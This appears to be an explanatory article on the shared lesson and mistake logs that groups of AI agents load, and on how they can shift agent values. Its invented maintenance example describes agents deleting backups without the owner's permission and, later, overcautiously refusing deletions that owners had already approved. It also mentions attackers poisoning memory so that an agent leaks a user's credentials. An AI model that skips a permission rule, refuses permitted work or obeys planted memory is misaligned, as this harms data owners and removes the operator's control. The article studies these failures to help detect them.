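# Required shared reflection logs in groups of AI agents, and how values drift through them

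## What a required shared reflection log is and why agents are given one

A required shared reflection log is a set of common files in which a group of AI agents must record what they have learned, what went wrong and what they are aiming for. Every agent must load these files before it starts a task. Operators use such logs because an agent otherwise starts each task knowing nothing of the last one. The files can also change how the agents behave in ways that nobody decided on. If an entry makes a safety rule look like an obstacle, and hundreds of later sessions load that entry, the group may come to treat the rule more loosely. Value drift is a lasting change that the log causes, without the operator's authorisation, in how agents trade off goals and limits.

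### Agents, sessions and memory files

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, such as a shell or a web browser, to carry out a task over many steps. One run from start to finish is a session. During a session, the model works from its context window, the text it can take in at once, which holds the operator's instructions, the task and the results of earlier steps. Each session starts with a fresh context by default, and whatever state the agent built up disappears when the session ends, according to *Using agent memory*, Anthropic's documentation for its hosted agents.

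A memory file avoids this problem because it is an ordinary text file stored outside the session, so one session can write to it and a later one can load it. Anthropic's product keeps these files in a "memory store", which looks to the agent like any other directory, and the documentation lists prior mistakes among the things worth carrying over. Many sessions can share one store. The operator chooses whether agents can only read it or also write to it, and by default they can do both.

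The model's weights, the numbers set in training, stay the same throughout, but they don't determine an agent's actions alone. The agent's next action *a* comes from a probability distribution *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*, *m*; *w*), where *x* is the task, *c* is the operator's instructions, *m* is the memory text in the context window and *w* is the weights. Replacing *m* with next week's version of the file can shift the distribution, sometimes a great deal, even if *w*, *c* and *x* stay the same.

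A collective is a group of agents that work for the same operator and share at least one store they can write to. Each item in their shared log is an entry. A curator, which may itself be an agent, merges, shortens, rewrites or deletes entries. The charter is the operator's statement of goals and limits, and the agents cannot edit it.

### From one agent's notes to a common store

Reflection began with single agents retrying single tasks. In *Reflexion*, Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) used an actor that attempts the task, an evaluator that scores the attempt, and a self-reflection model that looks at both and writes a short account of what to do differently, which the actor reads before trying again. They treat the agent's policy, the rule that maps situations to actions, as its memory and the model's parameters combined, and only the memory changes between attempts. On ALFWorld, a set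 of text-based household tasks such as finding a spatula in a drawer, their agent completed 130 of 134 tasks and continued to solve new ones over 12 rounds of retrying. The same agent without written reflections stopped improving between rounds 6 and 7.

Some of that gain could come from remembering the last attempt. So Shinn and colleagues also ran a question-answering test in which one version of the agent saw only the transcript of its last attempt and another also saw a written reflection. The version with the reflection scored 8 percentage points higher. The memory held only one to three reflections, so a bad one could not last long.

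In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a simulated town with 25 agents, each with its own running record of what it had observed, and had the model generalise from these records. The model scored every event for importance from 1 to 10. Once the scores of recent events added up to more than 150, the system showed the model the latest 100 records and asked for the three most salient questions they could answer. It then retrieved the records relevant to each question and asked the model for general insights, along with the numbers of the supporting records. From entries about a character's reading and writing, for example, the model concluded that the character was dedicated to research. The system stored these insights in the same memory, so later insights could be based on earlier ones and be several steps removed from the original observations.

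A modern lessons file looks most like the one in *ExpeL* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2023). The agent first collected successes and failures on training tasks. A model then reviewed these and kept a numbered list of rules, which it could add, edit, upvote or downvote. Each new rule started with a count of two. Upvotes and edits raised the count, downvotes lowered it, and a rule was removed when its count reached zero. On new tasks, the agent loaded the whole list and transcripts of similar past successes. Its success rate rose from 28% to 39% on HotpotQA, a question-answering benchmark, and from 40% to 59% on ALFWorld.

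The rules changed what the agent expected. Once its prompt included a rule about considering an item's typical use, it stopped looking for a pan in drawers and cabinets and went to the stove first. The prompt for writing rules told the model not to mention particular trials, so that the rules would apply generally. This also removes the circumstances that made a rule sensible. When Zhao and colleagues added the agent's own reflections to the rule-making step, HotpotQA success was 29%, about the same as with no memory. They suspect that some of the reflections were hallucinated.

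In these three systems, each agent drew on its own memory. Kim, He and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Transactive Memory*, tested a store that a whole population fills and reads. The name comes from Wegner's 1987 account of how human groups spread knowledge across their members and find it when they need it. Between 35 and 37 "producer" agents, depending on the benchmark, supplied records of tasks they had completed. The system cut each record into chunks of up to five steps and filed each chunk under the situation that came before it. The 34 "consumer" agents, which ran on different models, could then ask in the middle of a task for the chunk whose starting situation best matched their own.

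On ALFWorld's 274 test tasks, the consumers' average success rate rose from 47% without the store to 55% with it. It reached 64% when Kim and colleagues added a ranking model that had learned from earlier runs which chunks helped. Average steps per task fell from 11.8 to 10.3. On WebArena, where agents operate websites, the success rate was 18% without the store and 20% with it, a gain of about two more tasks solved out of 88.

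Consumers gained from weaker producers as well as from stronger ones. A producer's influence also had little to do with how much it contributed. Three producers accounted for 98.6% of the ALFWorld store, yet the other 31 supplied nearly a third of what consumers retrieved, about 23 times their share of the contents. This helps in a store of successful runs, but if a log also takes opinions about rules, one unusual contributor could have more influence than its number of entries suggests.

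Kim and colleagues found that agents did better on ALFWorld with each increase in store size they tried, though the gains were less steady on WebArena. *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026) studied agents that reuse experience across different users. Shared experience worked better than each user's own memory, mainly where that memory held nothing relevant, but larger pools did not reliably help.

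These results are decent evidence for pooling experience, but much weaker evidence for a compulsory reflection log. Kim and colleagues stored what agents did, without commentary, and left out failures. A planning model decided at each step whether to consult the store. They measured success and effort, so an agent that learned to skip a permission step would have looked like an improvement.

### Current use

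Large teams of agents can hardly avoid keeping some kind of common record. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes how 1,000 agents, one lead and 999 helpers, produced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. Each agent worked in its own sandbox without internet access. The agents coordinated through a code repository and a shared database, which they used to claim tasks, pass on notes and log finished work. Anthropic had learned the need for this during its first formalisation of the theorem, published in September 2026, when early attempts failed because the agents lost track of the work. A platform with a shared map of proved and unproved statements fixed the problem.

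The Fermat team had a proof checker that would reject a false step whatever the notes contained. Most collectives lack such a safeguard, and no comparable checker exists for a lesson about when to ask permission.

The cold start is as much a problem for small teams. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes running 16 agents through nearly 2,000 sessions over two weeks in early 2026. Each session started in a fresh container with no context. Carlini told the agents to maintain extensive progress files and update them often. Agents stuck on a bug frequently kept a running list of failed approaches, which was effectively a mistake log.

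Companies now sell shared memory as a product. *Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* (GitHub, 2026) describes a store that several of GitHub's agents share within one code repository. An agent that notices something useful can save it with references to the lines of code that support it. The prompt for each new session includes the most recent memories and an instruction to check their references before relying on them. In an A/B test, developers merged 90% of the coding agent's proposed changes when it had memory and 83% when it did not. That is strong evidence that a shared store can help in live use, at least for facts that an agent can check against the code. GitHub turned the feature on by default for individual paying users in March 2026 (GitHub, *Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026).

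A less well-supported figure appears in Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, which quotes the company Rakuten on a 97% cut in first-pass errors. The number is the customer's own and comes with no description of the comparison behind it. Anthropic's workplace assistant keeps separate memory for each channel, but Anthropic's *What Claude Tag remembers* explains that memory from public channels is shared across the whole workspace. Tencent launched a beta of Team Memory in August 2026. New items stay private until someone shares them, but Kerner (2026), in *Tencent's Team Memory shares AI agent memory across a team*, found no documented way to correct a wrong fact once other agents have read and reused it.

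### Three kinds of file and three duties

A lessons file holds general advice for future tasks, for example that a version number must match in three places. A mistake log records what went wrong on a particular occasion, ideally with the circumstances. A goals file lists what the agents are trying to achieve and which aims take priority when they conflict. The goals file is the most similar to the charter, since both are about priorities, but agents write the goals file and only the operator writes the charter.

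In practice, an agent's lessons and rules can share a file. Under OpenClaw's *AGENTS.md template*, the default standing instructions for a personal agent, the agent must document its mistakes and update AGENTS.md or the relevant skill file when it learns a lesson. AGENTS.md also contains the agent's "red lines", including the rule to confirm destructive actions that the user did not ask for. The template is for one agent's workspace. If a collective shared such a file, any member's lesson could end up next to a rule that limits all of them, or replace it.

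Operators can require agents to write to these files, to read them, and to comply with what they contain. Anthropic's *Memory tool* imposes the first two requirements. Whenever a developer enables the tool, the system prompt instructs the model to view its memory directory "BEFORE DOING ANYTHING ELSE" and to record its progress as it works. Zhao and colleagues imposed the third when they applied rules from HotpotQA to FEVER, a fact-checking benchmark. Their prompt said it was "MANDATORY" to follow the insights as closely as possible, and success rose from 63% to 70%. GitHub instead instructs agents to verify the contents first.

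| System | What it stores | Who reads it | Writing | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shinn and colleagues | Self-critiques | Same agent, same task | After each failed attempt | Always, the latest one to three |
| Zhao and colleagues | General rules | Same agent, new tasks | During a training stage | Always, the whole list |
| Kim and colleagues | Records of successful runs | 34 agents | Automatic | When the agent chooses |
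| Carlini | Progress files | 16 agents | Duty | No duty stated |
| GitHub | Facts about code, with references | Several agents per repository | When the agent chooses | Most recent ones, every session |
| Anthropic (memory tool) | Progress, status and thoughts | Later sessions | Duty | Duty |

No known experiment has given a group of agents a log with both duties for a long period and measured their values as the outcome. Any judgement about such a log has to combine results from systems that each have some of its features.

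### The cycle, with an invented example

A shared log works as a loop. Agents act, then write entries about what happened. A curator merges and shortens the entries, sometimes between sessions, as in the scheduled "dreaming" process of Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). Agents read the result and act again. If *L*ₜ is the log on day *t*, *E*ₜ the entries that agents write that day and *C* the curator's work, then

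*L*ₜ₊₁ = *C*(*L*ₜ, *E*ₜ)

and the entries *E*ₜ₊₁ describe behaviour that *L*ₜ₊₁ has already influenced. So a mistaken lesson can return the next day as apparent confirmation of itself. Outsiders can get into the loop too: Anthropic's documentation warns that an attacker could trick an agent into writing malicious content, which later sessions would then read as trusted memory.

In an invented example, an operator runs 50 maintenance agents on a company's servers, and each agent carries out 20 tasks a day. The agents must read the shared log and add an entry for every task, so together they load the log 1,000 times a day and add 1,000 entries. Their charter includes the rule "ask the owner before deleting data".

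In the first week, a full disk stops an important service. The agent finds old backups taking up the space, asks their owner for permission to delete them, and waits for the answer. It then deletes the backups and restarts the service. As its instructions require, it records in the log that asking the owner before deleting data delayed an urgent fix. The entry is true, and the agent followed the charter throughout.

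In the mistake log, that entry includes the date and the name of the service, and it records a delay the rule caused on one occasion. A curator might shorten it for the lessons file to "asking owners delays urgent work". Another agent might then add "resolve urgent faults without delay" to the goals file, and that goal would compete with the charter's rule even though nobody had changed the charter. Some of the 50 agents might respond by asking owners in advance which backups they can spare, which the operator would welcome. Others might label a job urgent and delete backups without asking.

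## Deciding what would count as value drift

Most operators would welcome the maintenance agents' early questions to owners but object to the agents deleting things without permission. Before they start monitoring, operators should write down which kinds of change they would accept and which they would count as drift, because afterwards almost any change can look like something the agents learned.

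Researchers use the word "drift" in several ways. *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?* (2026) uses it to mean acting on a fact that a newer one has replaced. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (Lam, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses it for stored knowledge that gradually departs from the truth, and *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) uses it for an agent's departure from its original objective. For a shared log, the operator has to define the narrower idea of value drift in a way that can be measured.

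### Beliefs, norms, goals and trade-offs

A belief is something the agent takes to be true, such as "the backup runs hourly". A norm is a rule about what the agent must or must not do, such as "ask first". A goal is a result the agent tries to bring about, such as keeping a service running. A trade-off is how much of one goal the agent will give up for another, or how much pressure it takes before the agent breaks a norm. Agents can keep all their original goals and norms and still change how long an outage they will accept while waiting for an owner to reply.

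A new belief can change what an agent does while its values stay the same. Suppose a database has frozen, and the agent can either restart it at once or copy the data first. In a simple model, it restarts at once if

*G* > *qC*

where *G* is the value it places on restoring the service sooner, *q* is the probability that a restart destroys data no backup holds, and *C* is the cost it attaches to losing that data. Let *G* be 10 and *C* be 200. An agent that thinks the backup runs weekly might put *q* at 0.1. The expected loss is then 20, so it copies the data first. If it reads in the log that the backup runs hourly, *q* might fall to 0.01 and the expected loss to 2, so it restarts at once. It cares about the data as much as before. But if other entries had led it to treat lost data as a minor matter, and *C* had dropped to 50, the expected loss would be 5 and it would also restart at once.

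The operator can tell these cases apart by stating the fact in the test. If the scenario says that the last backup ran six days ago, the agent with the new belief goes back to copying first, while the agent with the lower *C* still restarts. A probe is a fixed test scenario in which two goals, or a goal and a limit, conflict, and it should state the facts that matter to the choice. False beliefs can do as much damage as changed values, but the operator can fix them by correcting the entry.

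An agent can fail even when its log contains no false entry and its values have not changed. In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, the model DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed 36 of 306 questions even though it had all the relevant evidence. AI judges from two model families agreed that it had used an outdated fact in 16 of those failures, though human annotators tended to apply that label less often. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had a model navigate a small grid drawn in text. In three of the failures they describe, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into it.

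Okcu and colleagues also tried to measure beliefs and preferences separately, by reading beliefs from the model's internal activations and inferring preferences from its moves. Their preference model predicted 45% of held-out moves, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. If preferences are this hard to recover in a grid with 39 open squares, an operator can't expect to determine what a maintenance agent values. Checking whether the agent's choices have changed is much easier.

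### The same model with two logs

For a probe *x* and an action *a*, the drift on day *t* is

*D*ₜ(*a*, *x*) = *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*, *L*ₜ; *w*) − *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*, *L*₀; *w*)

where *L*ₜ is today's log, *L*₀ is the log as the operator last approved it, *c* is the operator's instructions, including the charter, and *w* is the model's weights. Suppose the probe is a full disk with old backups on it and an owner who will reply within 20 minutes, and the action is deleting the backups without asking. If agents do this 2% of the time with the approved log and 11% of the time with today's, *D* is 0.09, or 9 percentage points.

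This works because the weights are fixed. The model, the instructions and the scenario are identical on both sides of the comparison, so only the log can account for the difference. A company can't do this with its staff because they can't erase their memory of a year of memos. Pan, Chen and colleagues (2026) apply the same logic to single memories in *DriftGuard*. They restore an agent to the moment before an action and let it continue twice, once with its memories intact and once with one memory neutralised. The model, the state of the tools and the random seed are the same in both runs.

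In one of their cases, an airline-booking agent retrieved five memories. One looked suspicious but was harmless, and another looked routine but contained an attacker's payment address. Only neutralising the second stopped the agent from leaking the user's credentials. Someone reading the entries would have picked the wrong one. Measures of how much the text has changed have a similar weakness. Lam and colleagues define drift as one minus the cosine similarity between numerical representations of the current memory and of a true reference record. By that measure, a thorough rewording could score as a large change even if the agents behaved exactly as before, while removing the words "if the owner agrees" from one entry might barely affect the score.

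*Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) comes close to measuring *D*. The researchers gave eight models professional tasks with no memory, with neutral memories about the user's private life, or with memories that showed a trait such as impatience. A memory that the user skims novels, for example, should not affect how thoroughly a model checks a product catalogue. Critical settings changed for the worse at rates of 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with the biased ones. The researchers had picked scenarios that produced large effects, so the effects would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Some of the effect came from words shared by the memories and the tasks. When the researchers swapped memories between scenarios so that no key words matched, one model kept 85% of the effect and another kept 41%.

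Dabas and colleagues count a change in behavior as drift only to the extent that it exceeds the change neutral memories cause, because having any memory at all can change what a model does. The length of a shared log can also affect behavior, and today's version is usually longer than the approved one. An operator can pad the approved log with neutral entries to see how much of *D* comes from length alone.

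A model upgrade replaces the old weights *w* with new weights *v*, and comparing today's agents with the old baseline then mixes two effects:

*p*(*a* | *x*, *c*, *L*ₜ; *v*) − *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*, *L*₀; *w*) = [*p*(*a* | *x*, *c*, *L*ₜ; *v*) − *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*, *L*₀; *v*)] + [*p*(*a* | *x*, *c*, *L*₀; *v*) − *p*(*a* | *x*, *c*, *L*₀; *w*)]

After a model upgrade, the total change in behavior is the effect of changes to the log on the new model plus the effect of the upgrade with the approved log. Suppose the old model deleted without asking 2% of the time with the approved log, and the new model does so 5% of the time with the approved log and 6% with today's. The upgrade then accounts for 3 points of the 4-point rise, and the changes to the log account for 1. To separate the two effects, the operator has to run the new model with the approved log and take a fresh baseline.

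The same text can also affect one model more than another. In a simulated stock-trading task, *Inherited Goal Drift* found that recent models mostly kept to their goal under direct pressure but often strayed when their context began with the record of a weaker agent that had already strayed. The effect varied a lot by model family, and only GPT-5.1 resisted it consistently. A previously harmless log may therefore cause drift after a model upgrade.

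### What agents write and what they do

In the 1970s, Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, distinguished two accounts of a person's behaviour. The espoused theory is how people say they would act when asked. The theory-in-use is the set of assumptions that governs what they do, often without their knowing it. *Chris Argyris*, an introduction to this work on the site infed, gives the example of someone who rushes out of the office and blames a client's crisis, when the real reason is boredom with paperwork.

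In a collective, the advice in the log is the espoused theory, and behaviour on probes is evidence of the theory-in-use. Either can change without the other. The goals file might gain the line "resolve urgent faults without delay" while agents keep asking owners as often as before, and an operator who read only the file would raise a false alarm. Or the lessons file might still tell agents to always ask, while agents that have read 40 entries about slow owners start labelling backups as temporary files, which they think the rule doesn't cover. An operator who checked only that the rule was still there would miss this. The comparison with people isn't exact, because an employee can ignore a mission statement, whereas these agents load the log before every task and its wording influences what they do.

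Language models show this kind of gap between the values they report and the choices they make. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing But Not Doing*, gave ten models a standard questionnaire about values and then had them choose between actions in 3,000 situations taken from Reddit posts. The correlation between the values they reported and the values their choices reflected was 0.32, compared with 0.41 for 47 people who took the same tests. Rewording the prompt also changed the models' questionnaire scores more than their choices, with an average variation of 9.3% against 2.5%. Answering multiple-choice questions about other people's problems is different from acting as an agent with access to a server, but these results are still a good reason to base the definition on choices instead of on what agents write about their priorities.

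### Changes that resemble drift

Models usually sample their answers, so the same agent with the same log may ask an owner before deleting in one run and not in the next. *D* is a difference between probabilities, so the operator can only estimate it from repeated runs. If agents deleted without asking in 2 of 100 runs with the approved log and in 11 of 100 with today's log, the true difference could plausibly be from about 2 to 16 percentage points.

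Live records can also mislead when the mix of jobs changes. Suppose agents skip the question in 1% of routine jobs and 10% of urgent ones. If the urgent share of jobs rises from 10% to 50%, the overall rate rises from 1.9% to 5.5%, even though no agent treats either kind of job differently. A fixed probe avoids this because the job is always the same.

Bad behaviour present from the start isn't drift either. If agents delete without asking 20% of the time with either log, *D* is zero, and the operator has a serious problem that the log didn't cause. Such behaviour may be common, since *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) found harmful actions across 21 models in scenarios with no malicious instructions.

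Chen and colleagues call a harmful action misuse if the input is malicious or someone has tampered with the agent, malfunction if the agent fails because it is unreliable, and misalignment if a reliable agent acts harmfully on harmless input. For a log, an entry that an attacker planted would be misuse, and a software fault that cut the word "not" out of a rule would be a malfunction. Value drift in the ordinary sense comes from honest entries and working software. *D* measures the log's effect whatever the source of the entries or errors, so it can't separate these cases. The operator has to trace where the entry came from and should treat a planted one as a security breach.

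### The authorisation test

Agents are supposed to learn from the log, so some of the changes that *D* detects will be welcome. Lam and colleagues describe distinguishing drift from a legitimate update as an open algorithmic problem. For a shared log, the operator can decide by asking whether they would endorse the change after seeing the entry and its evidence. The evidence should include both the record of the original incident and the measured change in behaviour, because someone might agree that asking an owner delayed a repair but still object to agents now skipping the question 11% of the time.

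With 1,000 new entries a day, nobody can ask this about each one, so the operator needs to give some permissions in advance. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022) has a useful term, "preference-change preferences", for views about which ways of changing someone's preferences are acceptable. An operator might let agents use the log to update facts about the servers and suggest quicker ways to follow a rule, but require a signature for anything that affects when a rule can be set aside.

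This is close to another of Argyris and Schön's distinctions. In single-loop learning, people correct an error by finding a better method but keep their aims, as the agents do when they ask owners in advance. In double-loop learning, they question the aims themselves, which in an organisation can mean "setting new priorities and weightings of norms". Argyris thought organisations needed double-loop learning when conditions were changing fast, and a charter can be wrong. But only the operator should change the weightings. The agents can report that a rule is causing trouble without relaxing it themselves.

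A written definition might then count a change as value drift if, on a probe that settles the relevant facts, the probability of a listed action differs by more than 5 percentage points from its probability with the approved log. The difference must also still be there a week later, and the operator must not have authorised it. The 5 points and the week are only examples, and an operator would want a much lower threshold for irreversible actions.

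Once the operator approves a change, the new log becomes *L*₀. The operator should also keep the first approved log, because ten approved changes of 3 points each add up to 30 points, which the operator might never have accepted in one step.

### Hard cases

The entry about the delayed repair may cause drift even though it is true. It is evidence of how long owners take to reply, but not of how much delay is worth accepting to protect someone's data. If the operator reads it and adds an exception to the charter for owners who don't answer within an hour, agents that use the exception are following an authorised rule. If the operator does nothing and agents start skipping the question, that counts as drift, even if every entry in the log is accurate.

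Values can also drift towards caution. Agents that read a mistake log may begin to turn down routine deletions that the owner has already approved, or ask permission to clear a cache. They are then giving the charter's limit more weight, relative to getting the work done, than the operator intended. This is easy to miss because a refusal rarely causes an incident. The operator therefore needs probes in which the right action is to go ahead, with "declines the task" among the listed actions.

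The authorisation test is unreliable when the operator endorses a change only because the log was persuasive. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for AI systems that can change what their users want. In one example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some, he becomes a believer and wants more. He rates the first exposure at −100 and each later one at +100. A system that adds up his ratings as he gives them will convert him if it plans more than two steps ahead. No policy is best by the standards of both the original Bob and the converted one.

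Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards for such cases and find faults in all of them. Judging by the person's final preferences justifies any influence that succeeds in changing them. Judging by the initial preferences can lock people into views they would have had good reason to give up. A stricter standard accepts a policy only if every version of the person prefers it to having no system at all, but in some of their examples doing nothing is the only policy that passes. The argument is theoretical and uses toy examples, but it applies quite directly to the log. An operator who has read 300 entries about slow owners may sincerely approve a looser rule, but if that approval is the standard, the log's influence is being judged by a view the log helped produce. Judging by the operator's views before reading the log would rule out learning a true lesson from it. *The Value Change Problem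 (sequence)* argues that AI systems in general should neither cause illegitimate changes in people's values nor prevent legitimate ones.

No method fully solves this, but the operator can make the approval depend less on the log. The operator can check the incident records, which may include cases where asking saved a backup that somebody needed. Agents may never have written those up because nothing went wrong. A colleague who hasn't read the log can look at the same records and give a separate opinion. The operator can also write down, before reading the log entries, what would justify loosening the rule, such as three outages of more than an hour in a quarter.

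## Requiring every agent to write down lessons and mistakes

In the invented example, the agent had to log something after it cleared the full disk, and it wrote about the wait for the owner. It could just as truthfully have written that nobody had set an alert for a filling disk, or that the backups had no expiry date. Either entry would have given later agents something useful to fix without affecting the rule about asking.

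To write a lesson, an agent has to pick an event, decide what caused it, judge how widely that cause applies and turn the judgement into advice. The agent can do all of this in one sentence, and it can make a mistake at any step even if it reports honestly.

### From an event to an instruction

*Organizational Learning* (Levitt and March, 1988) reviewed research on how organisations turn experience into routines. Organisations leave a lot of experience unrecorded because recording it costs too much, and they distinguish success from failure more sharply than degrees of either. So if the target for a repair is 30 minutes, an agent that takes 31 has a mistake to report and one that takes 29 has nothing to report, although the repairs were nearly identical.

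Some events also make better stories than others. *Learning from Samples of One or Fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) examines how organisations learn from events that happen once or almost never. An event can seem critical because it changed what happened next, because it changed what people believed, or because it works well as a metaphor. An owner who slept through a payroll server failure is more memorable than 40 who answered within five minutes, so an agent that needs something to write about may well choose the owner who slept.

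The agent then has to explain what happened. Levitt and March call it superstitious learning when "the subjective experience of learning is compelling" but people misjudge the link between action and outcome. This often happens when the outcome would have been much the same whatever they did. In very good times almost any routine seems to work, so an organisation commits to whatever it tried early. In very bad times nothing works, so it keeps switching routines. Servers that recover by themselves could mislead agents in the same way. If one agent restarts a service, another clears a cache, and both see the fault disappear, the log ends up listing both actions as fixes.

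A possible case comes from the note-taking experiments in Anthropic's *The components of agent memory* (2026), one of which had models play the video game *Pokémon Red*. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reports in *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026) that Claude Fable 5 threw seven balls at one of the easiest creatures to catch and failed each time. It then added pauses between its button presses, caught the creature at once, and wrote a rule to change the timing after three failures. The timing may have mattered, but if each ball has a one-in-three chance, the next one would have worked a third of the time without the pauses, and the model would have written the same note.

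The delayed repair has at least two plausible causes: the rule about asking and the owner's absence. Levitt and March report that supporters of a policy tend to blame its failures on a lack of effort in pursuing it, while opponents conclude that the policy is wrong. An agent told to restore services quickly could easily reason as opponents do and complain about the rule instead of suggesting a second contact person.

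It is hard to tell from one case how far a lesson applies, and people pay too little attention to sample size. Suppose 5% of owners reply slowly. If agents ask 100 owners in a day, about five agents meet a slow one, and those five have something to write about. A later agent that reads only their entries sees five slow replies out of five. If all five agents were waiting for the same owner on the same morning, their entries record only one observation. Levitt and March warn that organisations make a similar mistake when they pool experiences that aren't independent and then overestimate the evidence for a shared lesson.

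March and colleagues discuss near misses in aviation, which can support opposite lessons. When a pilot narrowly avoids another aircraft, the event is evidence both that collisions are a real danger and that pilots can avoid them. An agent that deletes the wrong backup and then finds a second copy could write "check with the owner, this nearly destroyed the data" or "deletion is safe because copies exist". Working through what could have happened is one way to learn more from such events, and it might help agents too, although Levitt and March point out that an imagined history brings errors of its own.

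Finally, the agent turns a description into an instruction. A later agent that reads "Asking the owner delayed the repair by 40 minutes" can still decide that the wait was worth it, but "Don't wait for owners during urgent faults" removes that choice. Levitt and March observe that routines pass on the lessons of experience without the history behind them, so people who weren't there can't easily check whether a lesson still fits. Some organisations guard against this by declaring that an exception sets no precedent. An agent could do the same by adding "one case, no change to the rule".

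### When every task needs an entry

Most routine tasks teach nothing new. Suppose that 50 of the collective's 1,000 daily tasks teach something, and that agents record 40 of those lessons correctly. If every task requires an entry, only 40 of the day's 1,000 entries, or 4%, are sound.

Now suppose agents write only when they are confident that they have learned something. They still capture the same 40 lessons, but they are wrongly confident in 5% of the 950 tasks that had none, which adds 47.5 unsound entries on an average day. The share of sound entries is then

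40 / (40 + 47.5) ≈ 46%

These inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on them:

| When agents write | Sound entries a day | Unsound entries a day | Share that is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every task | 40 | 960 | 4% |
| When confident, 5% false alarms | 40 | 47.5 | 46% |
| When confident, 20% false alarms | 40 | 190 | 17% |
| When confident, 5% false alarms, but capturing only 20 lessons | 20 | 47.5 | 30% |

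Even with a false-alarm rate of 20%, the share is about four times as high as when agents are required to write. But agents that write only when confident may miss more real lessons, as in the last row.

Most of the 960 unsound entries would probably be filler, such as advice to check the configuration first. But if 2% weakened a rule, agents would add about 19 rule-weakening entries a day, compared with about one a day if they wrote only when confident and had a 5% false-alarm rate. A model required to produce a lesson will usually produce one, and the wording may not show that the lesson had little basis.

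A constant flow of new lessons also makes each one harder to test. Levitt and March warn that organisations that change things too often alter the situation before they can understand it, and so are likely to drift at random instead of improving. A log that takes in 1,000 pieces of advice a day would be an extreme case of this.

### Why mistake logs favour looser rules

Unsound entries may matter more when they push agents in one direction more than others, as they probably do with a rule like "ask the owner before deleting data". Every agent that asks has a delay to report, but when asking prevents a loss, the agent usually has nothing to report because the data is still there.

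Suppose that deleting without asking destroys something important once in 2,000 deletions. The chance that 1,000 such deletions pass without a loss is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

So about 61% of the time, agents could delete files 1,000 times without asking and cause no loss. If asking takes 20 minutes, preventing one loss takes, on average, 2,000 questions and about 667 hours of waiting. That is far too long for a folder of temporary files but worth it for the only copy of a company's accounts. But an agent that reads the log after 1,000 safe deletions will probably find many entries about delay and none about a loss.

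When a loss does happen, it may surface too late for anyone to connect it to its cause. For example, an owner might look for a backup three months after the session in which an agent deleted it. *Putting the individual in the context of the organization* explains Levinthal and March's argument that learning from feedback tends to be short-sighted because feedback close in time and place is more salient. People also tend to underweight rare losses when they rely on small samples of past experience, according to *Humans as intuitive classifiers*. Both works are about people, but a mistake log would give agents the same skewed sample even if they reasoned perfectly.

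The best-known case of this in a real organisation is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger. It broke up shortly after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven, because seals in a booster rocket had failed to hold back hot gas. Engineers had first found damage to such a seal after the shuttle's second flight, in 1981. The design didn't allow for any damage, but they analysed the problem and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle kept coming back safely. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the way people came to treat a departure from the design as normal because nothing had gone wrong so far. On Vaughan's account, they were following NASA's procedures for accepting risk, not knowingly breaking the rules, and each acceptance became a precedent for the next.

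A shared log could supply such precedents much faster. The shuttle flew 24 times in almost five years before the disaster, whereas 50 agents could make 1,000 deletions in a few weeks. The comparison is loose, because NASA's managers also faced pressure from launch schedules and budgets. But the same effect can occur without that pressure if agents often report delays and rarely report losses.

### The hot stove effect

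One bad experience can also make learners too cautious. Mark Twain wrote that a cat that sits on a hot stove lid won't sit on one again, even a cold one. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the hot stove effect after this. A learner that underrates an action stops trying it, so it never gets the results that would correct the mistake. If it overrates an action, it keeps trying it and finds out the truth. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains even if the learner only chooses the action less often instead of stopping.

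Sharing a log can make this much worse. Suppose restarting a service goes wrong once in 20 times but is still worth doing. If 50 agents with private notes each try it once, two or three get a bad result and stop restarting the service, while the others carry on. If they share a log, the chance of at least one bad result in 50 restarts is 1 − 0.95^50, or about 92%. If agents obey a single warning, the whole group then stops, and nobody finds out that the warning was too strong. Denrell and March found that the bias shrinks when learners adapt more slowly or remember less reliably. A log that every agent must load is a very reliable memory, so it should strengthen the effect.

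Whether agents become too cautious or too lax depends largely on how soon they see the harm and whether they trace it to the action. If a restart immediately crashes a service, agents will notice and may become too cautious. If the harm is rare or delayed, or falls on someone else, the log fills with safe results and agents are likely to become too lax. Agents that delete without asking would probably become too lax first and too cautious later. If one deletion in 2,000 causes a loss, there is an even chance that the first loss comes within about 1,390 deletions. Until that loss, the log would give agents reason to skip asking. After one well-publicised loss, they might refuse even deletions that an owner has approved.

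The hot stove effect can also weaken a safeguard, because agents can learn to avoid asking owners. If the first few owners reply slowly, agents may ask less often and so see fewer of the quick replies that would correct their impression. In that case both effects push towards looser behaviour.

Laxness may be the harder error to correct. *Learning in a noisy world*, a plan for experiments with people, predicts that learners will recover less easily from a lucky success than from an unlucky failure. The prediction is based on pilot work, and agents may differ from people.

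### Many notes, few notes and notes on failures only

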